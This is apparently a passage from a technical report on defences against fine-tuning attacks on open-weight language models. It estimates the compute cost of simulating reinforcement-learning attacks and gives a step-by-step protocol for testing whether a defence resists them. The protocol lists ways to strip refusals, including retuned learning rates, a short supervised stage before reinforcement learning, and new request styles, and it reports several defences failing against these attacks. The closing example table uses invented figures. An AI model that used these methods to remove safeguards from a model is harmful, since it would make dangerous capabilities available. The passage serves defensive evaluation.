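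Fifteen attacks like *Glasseek*'s would take about 23,000 GPU hours. They would take a month because the developer has to run them in sequence, starting each from the weights that the previous round of defence produced. More GPUs would shorten that time if the tools can use them effectively.

Tool calls also take machine time. At 60 calls per rollout, one attack makes up to 768,000 calls and fifteen make up to 11.5 million. If each call took one second on one machine, fifteen attacks would take 3,200 machine hours. Running a browser or a large test suite takes longer than a second. Even though DeepSeek was training R1 only once, it reports that slow evaluation kept it from applying large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering.

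### What developers of large open models have spent

DeepSeek's published figures show what these estimates would mean for a much larger model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 per GPU hour. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours. Apart from extending the length of text that V3 can handle, all later training took only about 5,000.

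Building the reasoning model R1 on top of V3 took another 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000. Of those hours, 101,000 went to R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, 41,000 to R1 itself, and 5,000 to creating supervised training data. The total leaves out DeepSeek's pilot experiments on a 30B model, which ran on older GPUs.

R1's training cost about 5% as much as V3's, and newer models probably devote a larger share of training to reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, describes dramatic growth in reinforcement-learning compute. Its example is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model released in November 2025, which was trained with reinforcement learning for four weeks on 200 GPUs, or about 134,000 GPU hours. R1-Zero used fewer GPU hours, though it has slightly more active parameters. *Understanding Reasoning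 from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are far too small to settle what a frontier developer should do, but the estimates suggest that the share can go above 5%.

### Scaling the attacks up

V3 and R1 have 671 billion parameters but use only 37 billion of them for any given token. The estimates assume that the compute an attack needs grows with these active parameters. Scaling up the run time that Feng and colleagues measured gives about 9 GPU hours for a short attack on a model of this size. Counting operations gives a lower estimate of about 4 GPU hours, because the attack's 13 million tokens take as much compute as 22 million tokens of pretraining, and DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU hours per trillion pretraining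 tokens. The table below uses the higher estimate.

Both figures assume short answers, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. R1-Zero's training provides an estimate of the GPU hours needed for longer rollouts. DeepSeek describes changes in the model's behaviour after step 8,000, so the training had at least that many steps and used at most 12.6 GPU hours per step. If each step had 512 rollouts, as DeepSeek reports for R1, an attack with 12,800 rollouts would be equivalent to 25 steps and take at most about 320 GPU hours.

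The table gives estimates for a model with 37 billion active parameters and compares them with the 2.788 million GPU hours that DeepSeek used for V3. The estimate for the agent is based on *Glasseek*'s run time, scaled up in the same way. The figures come from different GPUs, so small differences in the table mean little.

| Simulated attack | One attack (GPU hours) | Fifteen attacks | Share of V3's training | 750 attacks | Share of V3's training |
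|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,800 short answers | 9 | 130 | 0.005% | 6,600 | 0.2% |
| 12,800 answers as long as R1-Zero's | 320 | 4,700 | 0.2% | 240,000 | 8.5% |
| 12,800 rollouts of a search agent | 6,300 | 95,000 | 3.4% | 4.7 million | 170% |
| A complete run like R1-Zero's | 101,000 | 1.5 million | 54% | 76 million | 2,700% |

Compute is therefore not a good reason to leave short refusal-removing attacks out of defence training. A developer of a model like V3 could run a new attack for each of 750 defence updates and add a fifth of a percent to its training compute. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because all 671 billion weights have to be available even though few are active at a time. A defence like PATCHER also has to store an attack vector with one number per weight, which takes another 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per number.

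Reinforcement-learning attacks that remove refusals take the least compute to simulate, but attackers also need them least, because supervised fine-tuning and direct edits to the weights remove refusals too. An attacker who wants to teach a model a new skill has fewer alternatives to reinforcement learning, and simulating that attack takes far more compute.

### Short attacks and long ones

An attack usually removes refusals in fewer than 100 steps, so a 100-step simulation can cover the entire attack, at least against a model without a defence.

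Building a skill can take much longer. R1-Zero trained for thousands of steps, which would have cost an attacker about $202,000 at DeepSeek's price. That is well within the budget Wallace and colleagues assumed for their attacker. A developer who wants a limit on agency to withstand such an attacker can't assume the attack will stop after 100 steps.

Simulating the full run fifteen times would take 1.5 million GPU hours, more than half of what DeepSeek used to train V3 and ten times what it used for R1. The simulations need more compute relative to training as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training. If a developer uses a quarter of its compute for reinforcement learning and the attacker has enough compute for a run of the same length, fifteen simulations take almost four times as much compute as the model's entire training.

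If a developer simulates $N$ attacks, each covering a fraction $f$ of the real attack, the developer spends about $N\times f$ times the attacker's budget. PATCHER simulated 15 attacks of 300 steps and was tested against 2,000 steps, so its ratio is $15\times 0.15$, or about 2. TAR's knowledge safeguards used 750 simulations of 64 steps and were tested against 500 steps, which gives a ratio of 96. These ratios are easy to accept when an attack costs a few dollars. But if an attacker spends a million dollars, a developer using PATCHER's schedule would have to spend more than two million, around 40% of DeepSeek-V3's training bill.

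A more efficient attack lowers both the cost of the attack and the cost of simulating it, but doesn't change the ratio between them. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method that gives research agents more detailed feedback on their reports, matched the average score of an earlier agent, DR Tulu, after 140 steps instead of 1,900, and its training cost about $1,700 instead of more than $30,000. A developer could simulate the shorter attack for much less, but an attacker could also use it and then afford to train for longer.

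### Reusing attacks

For refusals, simulating a new attack for each of 750 defence updates takes little compute, so a developer doesn't need to reuse attacks. For agents, it would take more compute than training the model did, while reusing fifteen attacks would take about 3% as much.

The evidence for reuse comes only from supervised attacks, mostly on a 1.5B model, and it shows some loss of protection. When PATCHER used each attack vector for 200 updates, the real attack succeeded on 16.6% of requests in HEx-PHI, one of the three sets of harmful requests tested. The rate rose to 18.8% with 500 updates per vector and 26.5% with 1,000. On BeaverTails, the rates were 13.9%, 12.5% and 18.1%. Using each vector for 500 updates therefore looks like a reasonable compromise. It would take 30 attacks, or about 190,000 GPU hours for the search agent in the table, roughly 7% of the GPU hours used to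 train V3.

Reusing simulated attacks may work less well when the attacks use reinforcement learning, because their outcome depends on which rollouts the model samples. Developers could test this on refusals by comparing a defence that reuses each attack with one that runs a new attack every time. On a 7B model, the first would take 25 GPU hours and the second 1,250, so a university laboratory could run both.

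### Practising on a smaller model

A developer could also test the defence on a smaller model. Under the same scaling assumption, attacks on a 7B model cost about a fifth as much as attacks on one with 37 billion active parameters. When DeepSeek prepared R1, promising experiments on a 30B model gave it the confidence to scale up to 660 billion parameters.

That is a precedent for testing a recipe on a small model, but a developer can't transfer the attack itself, because an attack vector doesn't apply to a model of another size. The developer could train the large model on the text that the small model wrote during the attack, but that would amount to simulating the attack with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning.

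Settings may not transfer well either. Wilhelm and Kao compared models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters under the same compute budget and found that the best way to divide compute between generating rollouts and updating weights depended on model size. They also tested a procedure for choosing settings from small trial runs. It correctly identified whether a setting called for more or fewer updates, but the settings it selected did not improve the reward in the final test. The experiments used LoRA on mathematics with only a few random seeds, so they suggest that an attack might transfer poorly but don't measure how poorly.

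The defence may also get weaker as models grow. PATCHER protected Llama-3-8B much less effectively than the 1.5B model. The two models come from different families, so size may not be the cause, but a developer should still run the final attacks on the model it intends to release.

### Short attacks as stand-ins for long ones

Simulating only the beginning of a long attack would save the most compute. PATCHER provides some evidence that this can work within one kind of attack, as 300 simulated steps gave partial protection against 2,000 real ones.

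A skill may not develop so evenly. DeepSeek counted how often R1-Zero used the word "wait" while reasoning, a sign that it was reconsidering an earlier step. The word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. A simulation of 100 steps would have stopped long before this behaviour appeared, so the defence could not have trained against it.

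A short simulated attack should also use tasks that the model can just about do, or it will make no progress and leave the defence nothing to train against. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* trained a 100-million-parameter model on arithmetic problems that needed different numbers of steps. Reinforcement learning raised the model's reward on problems slightly harder than those it had mastered, but the reward stalled on problems that were much too hard or too easy. A real attacker could begin with the same tasks as the simulation and then move on to harder ones that it never reached.

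In the same experiments, reinforcement learning helped most when a fifth of the pretraining data consisted of fairly hard problems, improving the model's success on still harder ones by more than 22 percentage points. It helped less when the model had seen no such problems or a great many. If agent skills behave like arithmetic, a developer who reduces the examples of agents in the training data without removing them could leave the model in the state where an attacker's reinforcement learning works best. The result comes from a tiny model trained on artificial problems, and nobody has tested it on agents.

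Many companies that release a deliberately limited model will have trained a more capable version from the same starting weights, and they may be able to use that full training run as a simulated long attack. Subtracting the starting weights from the capable version's weights gives the attack vector at no extra cost. The vector would represent only one way of training the skill, and it would become outdated as the defence moved the weights away from where the run began. But a developer could try it before paying for a second run, to see whether training against long attacks works well enough to justify the cost.

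## How to check a claim that a model resists reinforcement-learning attacks

Someone other than the developer has to be able to test a defence. The closest thing to a standard test is TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues used to attack 21 models, but it doesn't include reinforcement-learning attacks. Six of its nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful answers and two fine-tune it on harmless text, all with supervised training. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and optimises the numbers that the model receives in place of words. Researchers could add a reinforcement-learning attack to the software, but until someone does, a reviewer has to put the test together. That takes about ten steps, and their order matters because later steps reuse earlier results.

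### 1. Fix the safeguard, the goal and the pass mark

The claim that a model "resists reinforcement learning" is too vague to test. The reviewer needs to know whether the safeguard is refusal, missing knowledge or a limit on agency, because an attacker would use a different reward against each.

The reviewer should also decide in advance what counts as a successful attack, by setting a threshold for harm and a minimum for general ability. The minimum matters because few attackers would want a model that has lost much of its general ability. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without limiting that loss, the model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%.

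The floor on an attacked model's score depends on which model sets it. Hossain and colleagues allowed each model to lose 10% of its own pre-attack score. The published TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the same Llama model without the defence. Under their rule, an attacked TAR model passes with 16%, whereas a floor set from the undefended model would require about 40%. The higher floor is closer to what an attacker wants, but a defence could then appear to resist every attack by ruining the model. A reviewer who uses it must therefore also report how much ability the defence removed before release.

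Small tests can mislead too. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training runs that went wrong, describes a comparison whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500. If a model gives no harmful answers to $n$ test requests, its true rate of harmful answers is, with 95% confidence, below about $3/n$. (The limit is the rate $p$ at which $(1-p)^n=0.05$, and $\ln 0.05\approx-3$.) Cao tested Reward Neutralization with 20 requests per subject, so the true rate for a subject with no harmful answers could still be 14%. With the 313 StrongREJECT requests, it would be below 1%.

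### 2. Make the attack work on the undefended model

The reviewer should first run the attack on the same model without the defence and record how much compute it needs to succeed. If the attack fails there, its failure on the defended model is not evidence that the defence works.

The undefended run is also a baseline for judging the other results. All 72 defended runs by Zloczower and colleagues ended with a more harmful model, but that is a weak criterion, since the smallest increase was 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1 (the average was 0.372). Comparing them with the same attacks on the undefended versions is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528, so three passes through the attacker's data had removed whatever protection the defences had added.

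### 3. Tune the attack again for the defended model

The attack settings that work best on an undefended model may work poorly on the defended one, so a defence can look strong just because nobody tuned the attack against it. Hossain and colleagues searched for settings separately for each model, trying learning rates spanning a factor of up to 1,000 and attack lengths from 16 to 1,024 steps.

The researchers also showed that a weak attack can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Several defences had been designed for attackers with small budgets, so they built a weaker attack with 2% harmful data and at most 64 steps. A tuned version of Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or more with every version of Booster and TAR in this comparison.

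The adaptive attacks that Feng and colleagues list for TokenBuncher vary the sampling temperature, group size, length, requests and reward, but not the learning rate. A reviewer should therefore try changing the learning rate first.

Defences also need tuning. In five of six cases, models kept more general knowledge when Hossain and colleagues tuned the defence than when they used its default settings. A reviewer who compares several defences should either use the models their developers released or run the same search for good settings on each defence.

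Each promising attack needs several runs. If an attack succeeds in 20% of runs, there is about a one-in-three chance that five runs will all fail ($0.8^5\approx0.33$). It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

### 4. Find out why a reward curve is flat

If the attacker's reward stays flat, the defence may be working, or the run may be broken. When the reward is stuck at zero, Verma suggests first checking whether rewards differ within a group, whether the program that finds the answer in the model's text works, and whether the reward for correct formatting is right. If the reward is above zero but the model solves no more tasks than before, the first things to check are whether the task is too hard for the model and whether success is too rare to learn from. These problems arose in ordinary training, without any defence.

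A defended model can also cause such a fault by accident. On MMLU-Pro, the TAR model failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers, often writing out the text of an option instead. A program that looked for a letter marked these answers wrong. When Hossain and colleagues graded the answers with a language model, TAR's score rose from 18% to 24%. An attacker trying to restore TAR's removed knowledge would probably use a similar program as the reward. It would give zero to some correct answers, and a reviewer could easily conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

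Some checks separate the two explanations better than others.

| Check | Broken run | Working defence |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same software on the undefended model | Reward stays flat | Reward rises |
| Give the scorer answers known to be good | Low scores | High scores |
| Train the defended model on a harmless task | Reward stays flat | Reward usually rises |
| Read the rollouts | Good answers with no reward, or answers cut off too early | Near-identical refusals, or nonsense |
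| Compare rewards within each group | Often all equal | Often all equal |

You can tell the cases apart by reading the rollouts, but not from the last check, which is the one a training program usually displays. The harmless task is useful because it tests the software on the defended weights themselves, but a model whose defence blocks all training would fail it too.

The reviewer should count successes, because averages hide the occasional high reward that lets an attack get started. If a 100-step attack produces no successes in 12,800 rollouts, the success rate is below about 0.023%. At a rate near that limit, an attacker who samples ten times as many rollouts could still see about 30 successes. These estimates assume independent rollouts and a constant success rate.

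A rising reward can also be misleading. Verma describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The final test should therefore use a different scorer from the one that supplied the reward.

### 5. Train until the results level off

Once the weights are released, the attacker decides how long to train. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues recommended that people testing image classifiers plot an attack's success against its number of steps and check that doubling the steps makes no difference. They thought few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues apply this advice to language models.

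Zloczower and colleagues saved each model at 21 points between step 1 and step 3,375. Their results show that a single measurement at the end is not enough. When they attacked Qwen3-8B protected with the defence VAA, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while the model's average on four general tests fell from 0.455 to 0.255. An attacker could have stopped at the peak. For Llama-2 protected with another defence, Vaccine, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and general ability rose from 0.451 to 0.537, so the attack had no drawback for the attacker.

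One combination of defense and model resisted the attack: VAA kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B at or below 0.069 throughout, at all three learning rates. The defended model started with a general ability of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one, so some of the loss in ability came before any attack. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once and say that a longer one might still succeed.

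The doubling test needs a different stopping rule for reinforcement-learning attacks. These attacks can make little progress for a long time before a few successes speed them up, so a flat start is no reason to stop. A better stopping point is the amount of compute the attacker's next-best option would take. If the raw pretrained model is public, for example, the attacker can instead teach it to follow instructions without any safety training. That takes at least about 300 times the compute of Feng and colleagues' attack on a 7B model, and resisting attacks larger than that adds little protection.

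Short attacks need to be tested in their own runs. Zloczower and colleagues point out that their early checkpoints came from a schedule designed for 3,375 steps, which raised the learning rate slowly at the start. An attacker who planned a short run would make faster progress, so a long run gives too high an estimate of the minimum training an attack needs.

### 6. Put supervised training before reinforcement learning

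A defence that makes a model's rollouts identical can't stop an attacker from training the model on a few answers with supervised learning before starting reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues tested this two-stage attack, but an undefended model should go through the same stages for comparison, since the supervised stage alone can remove much of a model's ability.

This attack is simple. Verma recommends getting supervised training to work well before starting reinforcement learning even for ordinary tasks, so anyone who has read a practical guide might try it. The reviewer should test several lengths of the supervised stage, including very short ones, because the attacker wants just enough compliance for the rewards to work and as little damage as possible. The exact kind of supervised attack probably matters less. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the most effective type averaged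 0.84 across the 21 models, compared with 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.81 for its LoRA version.

### 7. Change the style of the requests

An attacker can write requests unlike those the developer collected, such as the role-play that partly got past TokenBuncher, or use another language. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful answers in French and reached an average of 0.76, a little below the attacks in English.

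The reviewer should vary the requests in the attacker's training data separately from those in the final test. Changing only the test requests shows whether the attack's effects spread to new requests, while changing the training requests shows whether the defence covers them. People who have not seen the defence data should write both sets. If an attack succeeds and the developer adds its style of request to the defence data, the next test needs a new style.

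### 8. Use a program as the judge, on a harmless skill

Defences such as TokenBuncher and Reward Neutralization, which have been tested only against attacks that use learned rewards, still need a test against an attack that uses a verifiable reward. Running that test on a dangerous skill would require building dangerous tasks and, if the attack succeeded, would produce a dangerous model.

A harmless skill can stand in. The developer applies the defence to it as though it were harmful, and the reviewer tries to bring it back. The number puzzle Countdown would suit a test of refusals, since a short program can check each answer. The developer would train the model to decline these puzzles and to solve other arithmetic as usual. (Feng and colleagues' own Countdown run tested legitimate fine-tuning, so it is no evidence about resistance.)

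To support a claim that a defense limits agency, the model has to lack the skill, not just decline to use it. The reviewer could test this by inventing a command-line tool with its own rules and asking the model to complete tasks with it. An undefended model should start with a low but measurable success rate and improve under the attack. Otherwise, the attack may fail on the defended model only because it doesn't work on any model.

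Testing with a stand-in task checks the defence method, but it doesn't measure how hard the real skill would be to learn, since a toy tool may be far easier to learn than maintaining a network of servers.

### 9. Check that legitimate training still works

A defence that broke all fine-tuning would pass most of these tests, but few customers would want it. To check for this, the reviewer should train the defended and undefended models on the same harmless tasks, using both supervised and reinforcement learning, and compare how many steps each model needs to reach the same score.

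A defence can damage a model's ordinary abilities without protecting it from attack. Hossain and colleagues applied two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, to Llama models. The defences cut MMLU-Pro accuracy from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet the models still averaged 0.70 or more on harmfulness after the attacks. T-Vaccine's developers had measured ordinary ability only after further fine-tuning, which would not show how badly the released model performed.

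A weak model can also look resistant because it answers badly. Without safety training, Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.76 on harmfulness after the harmful attacks, and Qwen3-8B averaged 0.84. The smaller model refused almost as rarely, 12% of the time compared with 10%, but its answers were vaguer and less convincing. A reviewer should therefore report refusals separately from answer quality.

### 10. Report what the attack costs and what it leaves

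The most useful single figure is the attacker's cost on the defended model divided by the cost on the undefended one:

$$\rho=\frac{C_{\text{defended}}}{C_{\text{undefended}}},\qquad C=\min_a\frac{c_a}{s_a}.$$

For each attack $a$, $c_a$ is the compute for one run and $s_a$ is the share of runs that reach the harm threshold while staying above the ability floor. An attacker who repeats an attack until it works needs $1/s_a$ runs on average, so one success takes $c_a/s_a$ compute on average. The minimum, taken separately for each model, is the value for the attack that needs the least compute per success.

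If every run on the defended model fails, the reviewer can only give a lower limit on the average number of runs needed per success. Five failures out of five are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, since $0.55^5\approx0.05$. The attacker therefore needs at least about 2.2 runs per success on average, but may not need many more.

The ratio cancels out changes in hardware prices, which affect both costs, but the report should also give the absolute costs. Feng and colleagues' attack would cost about $3 to run on rented GPUs, so a tenfold increase would raise that to only about $30. The reviewer should also state the model's ability before and after the attack, the number of runs, and the compute spent searching for good settings. A ratio based only on training costs can still overstate the protection, because Kuo and colleagues got past TAR and SEAM without any fine-tuning.

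### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer claims that a 7B model keeps refusing harmful requests after reinforcement-learning attacks (the model and all numbers here are invented). On a general-knowledge test, the undefended model scores 60% and the defended model scores 58% before any attack. The reviewer counts an attack as successful if the harmful score reaches 50% and the model still scores at least 54% on the test, which is nine tenths of the undefended model's score. Each attack is run five times.

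| Model | Attack | GPU hours per run | Successful runs | Average GPU hours per success | General knowledge after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 5 | 1.6 | 59% |
| Undefended | Short supervised stage, then reinforcement learning | 1.0 | 5 | 1.0 | 57% |
| Defended | Reinforcement learning, settings unchanged | 20 | 0 | More than 44 | 58% |
| Defended | Reinforcement learning, settings retuned | 20 | 1 | 100 | 55% |
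| Defended | Retuned, with a new style of request | 12 | 3 | 20 | 56% |
| Defended | Short supervised stage, then reinforcement learning | 6 | 4 | 7.5 | 55% |
| Defended | Long supervised stage, then reinforcement learning | 4 | 0 | More than 9 | 41% |

The attacker's reward stays flat with unchanged settings. When the reviewer uses the same software to train the defended model on mathematics, the model's score rises, so the software can train this model. The rollouts from the failed attack are also nearly identical refusals, so the defence is the likely reason the reward stayed flat.

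The defence multiplies the compute needed for a successful attack by 7.5, from 1.0 GPU hours on the undefended model to 7.5 on the defended one. A developer who stopped testing earlier would report a factor of at least 28 (44 divided by 1.6). Runs with the long supervised stage don't count as successes because, although the model answers harmful requests, its general knowledge drops to 41%.

Four successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. If the undefended cost is exact, the ratio of defended to undefended cost could be anywhere from 6 to 21. Repeating the same attack would narrow this range faster than trying other kinds, unless one of them turned out to be cheaper.

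The reviewer also spent 240 GPU hours on 40 trial runs to find the settings for the best attack. At $2 per GPU hour, the search cost $480 and each success afterwards costs $15. Only the first attacker has to pay for the search if they publish the settings. If they publish the tampered weights, nobody else has to attack the model.
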